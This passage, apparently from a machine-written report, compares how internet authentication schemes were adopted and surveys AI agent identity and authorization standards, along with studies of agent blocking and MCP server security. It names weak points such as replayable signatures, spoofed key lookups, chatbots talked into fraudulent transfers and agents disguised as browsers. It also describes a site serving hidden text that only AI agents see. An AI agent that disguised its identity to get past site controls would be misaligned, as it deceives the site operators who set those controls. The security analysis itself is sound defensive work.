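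The complaint figures are more favourable. People reported 5.0 million unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in fiscal 2021 and 2.1 million in 2024, before the number rose to 2.6 million in 2025 (FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025*). But the FTC links the fall to its own crackdown on illegal telemarketing and to new rules. People may also have stopped bothering to complain, so signing could have helped without being the main cause.

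Many illegal calls carry valid signatures. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the company where the call began had signed 65% of the suspected illegal calls that an industry group traced in 2025. Only about 75 of the traced calls combined a faked number with an A grade, compared with about 1,000 others that a company further along the route had graded A or B. A scammer who legitimately rents a number can also correctly receive an A grade.

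False grades are common elsewhere. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B grade. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A grades to 3,978 calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

The FCC's 2022 review found STIR/SHAKEN effective as designed, as long as phone companies apply it properly (FCC (2024)). That condition is the weak point, because the caller pays the company that signs the call. According to a filing quoted by the FCC, these companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A phone company that gives a scammer an A attestation gains a customer while other people bear the harm, whereas an address holder that signs a false ROA mostly harms itself.

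The signatures still have some value. In August 2026 automated calls made up 1.6% of calls graded A and 7.8% of those graded C, so the grade is useful for call-blocking software. Investigators can also use a signature to see which company vouched for a call. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that phone companies refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. It also proposed stricter checks on the companies that hand over calls, which would address dishonest signers more directly.

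### DNSSEC: a signed root with few signed names

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into an address. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its DNS records, and the resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks the signatures. The IETF published a first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and a stable one in 2005. In 2025, 36% of users had a resolver that checked signatures, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain of them (APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026)).

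Weighting by use gives a similar result. About 10% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed names, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). Only 0.54% of queries were validated all the way to the user's side, which is a stricter test than whether the resolver checked. In 2024, Huston found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had not signed their most heavily used names.

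Huston blames the economics. A domain owner can't complete the chain of signatures unless every zone above the domain is also signed, and resolvers must handle larger responses for little direct benefit. A browser normally can't tell whether the resolver checked anything, so sites still need TLS, as they would even if routing were secure.

Edward Lewis, one of DNSSEC's designers, accepts the economic argument but also faults the design in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024). He explains that the designers expected individual domains to sign first and the root of the system last. The reverse happened. The root was ready in 2010, and by some estimates more than 90% of top-level and other infrastructure zones have signed, compared with under 10% of the names below them. The designers also tried to minimise contact between a domain and the zone above it, which gave administrators two kinds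 of key to manage instead of one.

A third explanation is that DNSSEC never had an equivalent of Let's Encrypt. Changing a key still often means copying data by hand between companies, and an error can take a domain offline. Country domains such as .ch, .cz and .se have automated the process. APNIC notes that most countries that have done so also have high signing rates, but they may have automated because their members already cared about DNSSEC. Automating .com would be a better test because it has 42% of the world's domains, but that requires approval from ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Better tools elsewhere have not yet changed the overall pace of adoption.

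### The five systems compared

| System | Who signs | Who checks | Who gains first | Could a gatekeeper refuse unsigned traffic? | Years from standard to majority use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPKI | Address holders | Networks, above all large carriers | Holders, once large carriers check | Not yet; it would drop about a third of routes | 12 (2012 to 2024) |
| HTTPS | Websites, with a certificate authority | Browsers | Each site and its visitors, at once | Yes, but browsers only warn | 17 or 18 (1999 to 2016 or 2017) |
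| DMARC | Domain owners | Mailbox providers | Owners whose names attract forgers | Yes; Gmail and Yahoo do so for bulk senders | Unclear for all domains; under 2 at US agencies after the 2017 order |
| STIR/SHAKEN | The caller's phone company | The recipient's phone company | Recipients, more than the signer | Proposed in 2026 for internet-based calls | No more than 8 (2018 to 2026) |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners, with the zone above | Resolvers | Hardly anyone, since sites have TLS | No; it would cut off most of the web | Not reached after 21 (since 2005) |

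Adoption was fast when there was an outside push on organisations that could comply on their own. A federal agency can publish a DMARC record without anyone's permission, and a website can install a free certificate in minutes. In China, three carriers and a registry could sign most of the country's routes. A phone company can sign every call and still lose the signature when a call crosses another company's old circuit, which is why it took so long after the legal mandate before most calls arrived signed. DNSSEC also depends on other parties, but it has had no such mandate.

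Gatekeepers have been cautious about refusing unsigned traffic, although refusal appears to be effective for email. Chrome waited until nearly all page loads were encrypted, and Google's strictest rules covered only bulk senders, many of whom already met most of the requirements. Carriers still accept unsigned routes. A gatekeeper that refuses traffic too early loses its own users, so refusal works better for completing adoption, or for moving a group that can easily comply, than for starting adoption.

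Wide adoption did not guarantee protection either. Organisations tended to do only what the rules required. Federal agencies had to work towards rejecting forged mail, while bulk senders could satisfy Google's rule with a policy that rejects nothing. The failure is more serious in telephone signing, where the companies that vouch for callers profit from the calls.

Five cases can't show how much each condition contributed, because there are more plausible causes than cases. For HTTPS, free certificates, browser warnings and search rankings arrived together. The sample also leaves out systems that vanished, such as S-BGP and soBGP, and those too obscure to measure. Three of the five cases depend heavily on decisions by US companies or regulators. The percentages measure different things (routes, page loads, calls and domains), and the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting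 from Netscape's 1995 release would add four years to the HTTPS figure, and counting from the first DNSSEC standard would add eight years to the DNSSEC figure.

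## How can an AI agent prove who runs it and what it may do?

In the earlier example, a bank's customer asks a travel assistant for a room in Lisbon at no more than €150 a night, and a hotel chain receives a request from software it knows nothing about. By late 2026 the software company could sign the request, and the customer could grant the assistant access to a hotel account and sign the terms of the payment. Each proof works on its own, but connecting them is difficult when several organisations handle the same task.

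### Web Bot Auth: signing each request

Websites usually recognise an automated visitor by its internet address or by the name it gives in the User-Agent header. Anyone can copy the name, and the address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. An operator could instead agree on a secret with individual sites, but not with every site on the web.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe an alternative called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their text is a draft of an IETF working group. In the Lisbon example, it would work as follows:

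1. The software company creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website and gives the agent the private key.
2. The agent prepares a request and chooses which parts to sign. These must include the name of the site it is calling and the address where the software company publishes its keys.
3. The agent signs those parts, together with a creation time and an expiry time, and adds three headers to the request.
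4. The hotel reads the address from the request, fetches the file over HTTPS and finds the key that the request refers to. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. The hotel verifies the signature and decides how to treat the request.

A request for a list of rooms might look like this, with the key's fingerprint and the signature shortened:

```
GET /rooms/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.hotel.example
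Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
    keyid="7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mB4x...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the software company's website. "Signature-Input" lists what the signature covers: the method (GET), the hotel's site, the page and the Signature-Agent line. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for five minutes from noon UTC on 1 December 2026.

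The draft allows agents to sign less than this. If an agent signs only the site's name and its own key address, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature for any other page on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a copied signature to work. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a request unless the agent includes a fingerprint of them. A booking's dates would be in those contents, so a proxy could change two nights to three without invalidating the signature.

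The hotel has to look up the key under the address in the request, not search all the keys it has seen. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on one site, sign a request with it, and name the travel company's site in that request. If the hotel already held the fraudster's key, the signature would match and the hotel would attribute the request to the travel company. The travel company could not detect this, because the hotel would never fetch the company's file.

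### What does a valid signature leave open?

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for what it is asking. They leave all three questions to the site.

The HTTPS connection shows that the keys came from the named domain, so whoever controls the domain vouches for them. The hotel still has to find out which company that is and whether to trust it. A fraudster can register a domain, publish keys and produce valid signatures, then move to a new domain when sites block the old one. The protocol is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them across requests. It comes close to proving who runs the agent when a well-known company uses a well-known domain, but with an unfamiliar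 domain it proves only that the same party has come back.

The draft also has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals the assistant's key, the software company can remove it from the published file, but the hotel may keep accepting it until its saved copy of the file expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. If the hotel can't reach the file, it has to keep the saved copy, because otherwise an outage at the software company would disable all the company's agents.

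Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing one. An unsigned request could come from a person, an honest agent or an attacker.

The draft doesn't cover delegation. A request can carry more than one signature, for instance when an agent works through a remote browser that another company runs. If both sign, the hotel can see that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

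### OAuth: permission from the customer

The assistant needs the customer's permission to book through their account, usually granted through OAuth 2.0. This IETF standard, published in 2012, lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. The assistant sends the customer to the hotel chain's login page, where the customer signs in and sees what the assistant is asking to do, such as make bookings but not view past stays. If the customer agrees, the hotel chain's authorization server issues an access token, which the assistant attaches to each request.

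The token shows that the customer allowed this application certain kinds of access. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use it. A 2023 standard can tie a token to a key so that the token is useless without it, but services have to choose to support the standard.

Permissions in OAuth also tend to be broad. Permission to make bookings covers a €900 suite as well as a €140 room. Another extension can carry detailed limits, but Dick Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, argues that it does not scale because both sides have to agree in advance on how to write down each kind of limit. That is feasible for one service but not for every service an agent might find. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and now proposes an alternative for agents, also objects that each authorization server gives an application a different identifier, so GitHub does not recognize the one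 Google issues. That was acceptable when a developer registered with a few services before launching a product, but agents discover the services they need while working.

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) describes a common practice in customer support, where a company gives its chatbot a service account with access to every customer's data instead of asking for each customer's permission. This was a tolerable risk when bots followed fixed scripts that the company's own staff had written. An AI model with what the paper calls a "god-like" token might put the wrong patient's name on a prescription, or a fraudster might talk it into transferring money from someone else's account. A token issued for one customer limits such mistakes to that customer's account.

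### How does the Model Context Protocol use OAuth?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives AI models a common way to use outside tools and data. A hotel chain could offer its booking service as an MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a remote server that wants it uses OAuth. The June 2025 version of the specification sets out the sequence:

1. The agent calls the hotel's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the agent which authorization server to use.
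2. The customer logs in there and approves the access.
3. The agent requests a token for this particular MCP server and calls the server again with it.
4. The server checks that the token is meant for it and rejects tokens issued for other services.

An MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to another service. If the hotel's server needs to call a payment company, it has to get a separate token there. This prevents a careless or malicious server from using the customer's permission elsewhere. It also means the payment company doesn't receive the record of the customer's consent unless something else passes it on.

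A later version, from November 2025, reduced the registration problem. An application can now identify itself by the web address of a document that describes it, so it no longer needs a different identifier from every authorization server. Web Bot Auth lets a site find an agent's keys through the same kind of document, so the same address could appear in both the request's signature and the OAuth permission. That would help a hotel match the signature to the permission, at least when one agent does all the work.

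### Payment mandates: a signature on the purchase

An OAuth token may let the assistant make bookings, but the hotel and the customer's bank also want to know whether the customer agreed to this particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record that agreement.

If the customer is present, the hotel signs an offer stating the room, the dates and the price. The customer's device displays the offer, and the customer signs it with a key stored on the device. The agent cannot then substitute a different hotel or a higher price, because the signatures would no longer match.

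If the customer is away, the agent relies on a mandate that the customer signed in advance. It might expire on Friday and allow a hotel in Lisbon at up to €150 a night. But if the mandate left out the dates of the stay, the agent could book the wrong week and still be within the limits. The customer has to think of each restriction beforehand or trust the agent to write a complete mandate.

AP2 has another mandate that shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank can use this to judge the risk of fraud. If the customer later disputes the charge, the signatures give everyone evidence that the customer's key signed the terms, though not that the customer read them.

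### Agent cards: finding another agent

The travel assistant might hand part of the job to another company's agent. It can find that agent and send it the task using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Each agent has an agent card, a file that gives its name, operator, skills and address, and the ways a caller can log in.

Operators have had the option of signing these cards since version 0.3 of the protocol, in 2025. A signature shows that the card has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It doesn't show that the agent is good at what the card claims, such as booking hotels.

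An agent card describes the agent that receives a request, while Web Bot Auth identifies the agent that makes it. The card lists the login methods the receiving agent accepts but does not supply the credentials, so the caller still needs OAuth or something similar.

### One booking, two agents and a hotel

Suppose the travel assistant hands the booking to a specialist agent run by a second software company. The customer has already approved the assistant's access to the hotel account and signed a mandate for up to €150 a night. The hotel charges the card through a payment processor.

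| Handover | Proof that arrives | What the recipient can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to travel assistant | The bank's login identifies the customer | Nothing important yet |
| Travel assistant to specialist agent | The assistant's signature and the mandate | Anything the customer asked for that is not in the mandate |
| Specialist agent to hotel | The specialist's signature, the mandate and perhaps an OAuth token | Whether the assistant gave the specialist this job, and on what terms |
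| Hotel to payment processor | The mandate and the hotel's own credentials | Whether the customer gave either agent access to the hotel account |

Anyone can check the customer's signature on the mandate, so it can be verified at every step of the transaction. Each Web Bot Auth signature covers a request to a particular site, so it doesn't carry over to later steps.

The OAuth token, which the hotel chain issued to the travel assistant, causes the most trouble. If the assistant passes an ordinary token to the specialist, the specialist can use it, but the hotel can't tell from the token that it was passed on. If the token is tied to the assistant's key, the specialist can't use it.

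Under a 2020 IETF standard for exchanging tokens, the assistant could instead ask the hotel chain for a new token that names the specialist as acting for the customer. The hotel chain would have to support such exchanges and have some reason to trust the specialist, a company it may never have dealt with. The token can also list everyone who acted earlier in the delegation, but under the standard, recipients must not base access decisions on that history. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* says that OAuth can handle one party acting for another, but that identity, accountability and the limits on permission can fragment when a second agent calls a third.

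The specialist could therefore book three nights when the assistant had asked for two. If the mandate limited only the nightly price, every signature and token would still be valid. The travel company's logs might contain the original instruction, but the hotel has no access to them.

### Two unrelated proposals called AAuth

Two groups have proposed ways for users to give agents authority, and both chose the name AAuth. Pat White's *AAuth* (2025) used the name first, in May, for an OAuth extension that lets an agent ask its user for permission and wait for the answer. In October, White and Jonathan Rosenberg broadened the proposal to cover customers who reach an agent by phone or text message and so can't visit a login page.

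The proposed solution copies what human support staff do. The agent asks for several personal details, such as the caller's full name, date of birth and the last four digits of a US social security number. It sends them to the authorization server, which issues a token for that customer only if all the details match. If the AI model mishears or invents one of them, the combination will probably match no customer, and the server will refuse to issue a token.

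How well this works depends on how many details the server requires. If a hospital with a million patients asks only for a date of birth and the last four digits, a random wrong combination would match some patient about once in 300 tries, since there are about 292 million possible combinations over 80 years. Adding the full name makes an accidental match far less likely. Rosenberg and White acknowledge that a model may produce a famous person's date of birth from its training data, and they recommend requiring details that are harder to guess. But the method, like human call centres, offers little protection against a caller who has stolen someone's details. Much of the technical specification was still unwritten when their draft expired in April 2026.

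Hardt's AAuth is a separate and much more ambitious design. Hardt (2026) published it in January as *Agent Auth Protocol*, and it had reached its eleventh numbered revision by 25 September. Every running copy of an agent has its own key and an identifier from its provider. Customers choose a person server, which represents them, records what their agents do and decides what to allow.

Hardt defines five ways to use the system. In the simplest, the agent signs its requests and the hotel decides what to do based on who the agent is, much as with Web Bot Auth. A version with more protection for the customer works like this:

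1. The agent gets a token from the customer's person server that tells the hotel which customer it acts for.
2. The hotel replies with a signed statement of the access that the booking requires.
3. The agent takes this statement to the person server, which asks the customer if necessary and issues a token for that access.
4. The agent presents the new token to the hotel. It signs every request with the same key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

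An agent can also create sub-agents, each with its own key, but sub-agents cannot create further sub-agents. A sub-agent's requests to the person server must go through its parent, which can refuse or limit them. When the person server withdraws the parent's permission, the sub-agents can get no new tokens, and their existing ones expire within an hour.

This arrangement covers only agents from the same provider. The specialist agent in the Lisbon example comes from another company, so it would need its own permission from the person server. Hardt rejects the easily checked rule that each company in a chain must receive narrower permission than the one before it, because that rule would block normal business. For example, a flight booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the customer nor the first agent could do directly. The person server instead evaluates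 each step against a plain-language description of the task, called a mission, and a log of earlier steps. It might check, for example, whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

Answering that question takes judgement. Hardt expects either the customer, an automated system, or another AI agent to decide. A strict rule would stop some legitimate purchases, while a supervisor that relies on judgement can be careless or deceived.

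### Who should see the chain?

Earlier revisions of Hardt's AAuth listed the previous agents in the token that the hotel received. Hardt removed the list because the hotel has no relationship with those agents and can't evaluate them, and because the list reveals which tools the customer uses. Now only the person server holds the full record.

When a person server vouches for the customer, the hotel doesn't learn which agent is calling or who provides it. Hardt wants customers to keep their account and history when they switch agents, and wants to prevent services from favouring particular providers. But a hotel can't use these tokens to block a company whose faulty software causes it problems. Web Bot Auth gives the hotel a domain to block but no information about the customer.

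The hotel also has to decide whether to trust the person server. Any person server can vouch for a customer to any service without prior arrangement. This makes it easy to start, but the hotel may know nothing about the server, and Web Bot Auth has the same problem with unfamiliar domains. A hotel can delegate the decision to its own access server, but then it has to run another system.

Heather Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at the IETF's San Francisco meeting were still discussing basic questions, including whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to a single running copy of it, and what a service needs to know about a sub-agent. The meeting also included an exploratory session on how to trace delegation between agents.

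Flanagan sees good reasons for tracing, mainly to settle who is liable when an agent exceeds a budget or buys the wrong thing. But she worries about what the records would reveal. A list of visited airline sites reveals less about someone than an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service can often check that an agent has permission without knowing who granted it, which is a reason to keep the full chain from the hotel. However, a person server that holds the chain for thousands of customers would be an attractive target for attackers.

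### AIMS and the work at NIST

A group with members from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies takes a more conservative approach in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends ways to use existing standards and proposes no new protocol. Its AIMS framework treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a program running on a company's servers. Companies already have systems that give workloads identities and short-lived credentials.

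According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March 2026 version divided the problem into nine components and required each agent to have exactly one identifier. It called fixed API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs use, "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2 sells certificate services, so it has an interest in that advice, but the reasoning is sound because a key that stays the same for years gives a thief much more time than a credential that expires in an hour.

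The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for programs that run across several systems, has since adopted the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues as the basis for its own. AIMS therefore has more formal support than Hardt's AAuth, which remains one person's submission. The AIMS draft's intended status was informational, so even a finished version would be advice.

Hardt objects that workload identity stops at the edge of a single company's systems. This is mostly a problem of trust, since the same tools work between two companies that agree to accept each other's credentials. A bank and its software supplier could easily make such an agreement, but a hotel chain can't make one with every company whose agent might try to book a room.

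The US standards agency, NIST, has also started with agents inside the company. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its draft concept paper from February 2026, asked how a business might identify the agents on its own systems and what support companies were seeing for MCP. The project's first stage does not cover the hotel's problem. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might.

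*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of non-binding design principles by Booth and three colleagues (2026). It is the second post in a blog series on agent identity, authentication and authorization.

### What is a standard, and what is still a draft?

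The parts that work between two parties are the most mature. The IETF has finished OAuth, token exchange and a general method for signing web requests, and Web Bot Auth builds on that signing method. Companies and industry groups publish specifications such as MCP, A2A and AP2, which anyone can implement but have not been through the IETF's process. Card companies also run their own programmes, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay.

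| Mechanism | What it can prove | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | The holder of a key signed parts of a request | IETF standard since 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth | The key belongs to a certain web address | IETF working group draft |
| OAuth 2.0 | A user allowed an application certain access | IETF standard since 2012 |
| Token exchange | One party may act for another | IETF standard since 2020 |
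| MCP authorization | A user allowed an agent to use a certain server | Industry specification, based on OAuth |
| A2A agent cards | A key holder published this description of an agent | Industry specification; signing is optional |
| AP2 mandates | A user's key signed the terms of a purchase | Industry specification |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent may pay with a certain card | Commercial product |
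| AIMS | Nothing new; it explains how to combine existing standards | IETF working group draft |
| Hardt's AAuth | A person server approved each step | Individual draft |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | A caller's personal details match one customer | Expired draft |
| NIST's design tenets | Nothing directly; they are design advice | Blog post |

A software company could build most of the Lisbon booking with these tools today if one agent did all the work and the hotel agreed to check its credentials. If the specialist agent were also involved, the companies would need a private agreement about who may act for whom, because Hardt's proposal for companies without such an agreement is still an individual draft.

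## Who is adopting agent credentials, and what do they gain?

The travel company in the Lisbon example would gain from signing its agent's requests only if the hotel, or a company that filters the hotel's traffic, checked the signatures. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare can verify such signatures for the sites it protects.

The amount of signed traffic is hard to measure because, unlike a ROA, a signed request is not public. Only the site that receives it and any intermediary in front of that site can see the signature. An operator's published key shows that it can sign requests, but not how often it does. The draft standard by Meunier and Major lists signing tools in several programming languages and plugins that let two common web servers check signatures, but developers can publish such tools long before any busy site uses them.

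Researchers have instead measured how sites treat agents that can't prove their names, and how many tool servers ask agents for credentials.

### How do sites treat an agent that can't prove its name?

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on the 10,000 most popular web domains and got usable results for 4,705. The researchers requested each page as the Chrome browser and then under 15 other identities, nearly always changing only the name in the User-Agent header. Each round included three Chrome requests, and the researchers counted another identity as refused only if all three had succeeded. They repeated the test on 2,047 less popular sites.

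| Name the program gave | Popular sites that refused it | Less popular sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that fetch pages for a user (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's) | 17.7–21.2% | 7.8–10.9% |
| Crawlers that collect training data | 25.3–27.8% | 19.7–22.1% |
| Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.5% |

Only 0.5% of the popular sites refused the program when it identified itself as Firefox, so changing the name alone did not cause the refusals. The rates also depended on where the requests came from. The table's figures are for a university network, while from a datacentre in Australia, 6.6% to 11.9% of popular sites refused the three user agents.

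All these names were false, since the researchers do not work for OpenAI or Google. To test whether sites were blocking the agents or the impersonation, they used Anthropic's real page fetcher to request 180 pages where their imitation of it had been blocked. The fetcher retrieved 77% of them. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and it skipped another 14% because of robots.txt files or other opt-outs. Most sites had therefore been rejecting an unproven claim to be Anthropic's agent.

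The real fetcher connected from an internet address that Anthropic has published, and sites can use such addresses to verify a visitor's name. A signature would work equally well only if the companies that now check addresses accepted it as proof, and the result does not show that they would.

Sites also admitted many bots that offered no proof of identity. Among sites that use Cloudflare, 27% refused the imitation ChatGPT agent but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot. Among sites that use its competitor Akamai, 45% refused the imitation and 32% refused the unknown bot. An unsigned bot could therefore avoid most refusals by sites that use Cloudflare if it used an unfamiliar name. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep using their existing checks on addresses and reputation while signatures spread, and they let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests.

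### How many MCP servers ask for credentials?

MCP servers give AI models access to tools and data, so one might expect them to check who is calling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied correctly.

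Of these MCP servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without credentials, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication. OAuth became part of the specification in March 2025, a little over a year before these figures were measured.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, put online without a login. Anyone who found it could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses and phone numbers.

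*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. This includes servers that used fixed tokens or keys, so the comparable share in the larger study is about 70%. The two samples also differ. Some fixed tokens in the audit were empty or easy to guess, so they offered little protection. Across a wider group of 640 servers, the audit found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's own machine without requiring credentials.

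OAuth did not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaws involved automatic registration, which lets applications unknown to the server sign themselves up. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, so the 119 were probably less well protected than average.

These studies count a hobbyist's server the same as a bank's, and they reveal little about how companies manage their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treated an agent as a separate party with its own identity, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. If several agents share a key, the company can't tell from the key which one placed an order, and it can't cut off one agent without cutting off the others.

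### Should an agent operator sign, stay silent or pretend?

Agent operators want access to websites. In the October measurements, the imitation Anthropic agent lost access to 17.7% of popular sites by giving its name without proof. If the real fetcher's 77% success rate applied to all of those sites, proof would reduce the loss to about 4%.

Pretending to be a browser also works. When the researchers' simple program called itself Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names disappeared. Disguise works even better for an agent that controls a full browser. Such a browser lost access to 19.3% of sites just by calling itself the ChatGPT agent, and could regain them all by using Chrome's name again. An operator that cares only about access therefore has a good reason to disguise its agent, perhaps even if it can prove its identity.

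Proving its identity can also disadvantage an agent, because a site that recognises it can treat it worse than a person. Chen and colleagues found a major news publisher that sent every AI visitor a special page containing a bank's sponsored text, which people using browsers did not see. They found only four sites with text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. But agents pass on what they read, and their users would have no way of knowing that the page had been different.

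Large operators that own blocks of IP addresses can already prove their identity to many sites, so signing gives them little extra access. Small operators often share rented addresses with a cloud company's other customers, so they have more to gain from signing, provided that sites accept signatures from companies they don't know.

### What do sites and content delivery networks want?

Site owners want control over who visits, and a signature lets them limit or block one operator without blocking everyone who rents machines from the same cloud company. Some also want to be paid, and 3.9% of refusals in the October measurements were requests for payment. Retail, travel and finance sites tended to refuse every automated name, so the hotel's site in the example might refuse the assistant even if it recognised the company behind the assistant.

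These sites have commercial reasons to be cautious about agents. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. A hotel that earns money from room upgrades may prefer customers to visit its website themselves. Signatures help the hotel recognise the agents that sign, but an agent operator that expects to be blocked has no reason to sign.

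Many sites leave the filtering to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that delivers a site's pages to visitors and can block unwanted traffic. These companies already sell protection against bots, so recognising legitimate agents is a natural addition to their product. They can also fetch an agent's key once and use it for thousands of customers, which takes less work than each site fetching it separately. Cloudflare, Meunier's employer, would therefore benefit if the standard succeeded.

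Their rules do not always match what a site has published. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away, yet 88% of the refusals of user agents came from sites whose file did not exclude those agents. The owner may have chosen a strict setting at the network or left a default switched on. Either way, an operator can't tell from the file whether its agent will get in.

### Card networks and users

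Card networks are mainly concerned with what happens when a purchase goes wrong. If a customer says they never ordered the Lisbon room, the customer, the bank or the hotel has to bear the loss, and the network's rules help decide which. A signed mandate would help settle such a dispute. Registering agents, as Mastercard does for Agent Pay, also lets the network exclude any that cause too many disputes.

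Card networks have an advantage over content delivery networks because banks and merchants have already accepted their rules to take part. Card networks could require credentials for payments by agents without waiting for the rest of the web to agree. But this would cover only the payment, so an agent comparing hotel prices would still have to get past each site's filter.

Users get more complete answers when their agents can open more pages. Chen and colleagues had AI models answer questions from block pages instead of the real ones. The share of pages with materially different answers was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than the normal variation between two visits to the same page.

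The loss of privacy depends on how many people share a key. If a company signs for a million customers with one key, its signature reveals little about any one of them. Someone who runs a personal agent may be the only user of its key, so every site they visit could recognise them, and the sites could combine their records. Flanagan worries about this kind of tracking across services. Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or a role instead of a person, and they advise against using the protocol for agents that should not be identified.

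### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tested whether a site can use the law to keep out an agent that does not identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of disguising the assistant's activity as ordinary browsing. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

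On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order. Much of the ruling depended on how Comet works (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which punishes accessing a computer without permission. The judges decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

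The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision is limited to the facts before the court, and the outcome might differ for an agent that visited Amazon from its operator's own servers. The judges also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, notes that this leaves open whether Amazon could pursue its own customers for using an agent.

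Amazon has since shifted its argument towards contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already written that Muse could use people's passwords without seeing them.

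A signature would have resolved only the first complaint. Amazon wants agents to operate openly, but it also wants the right to refuse them, and Meta had declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse. Signing would have made Muse easier to block. Amazon blocked Muse without a signature, so a site with enough resources can detect at least some agents that don't sign.

### What have governments required?

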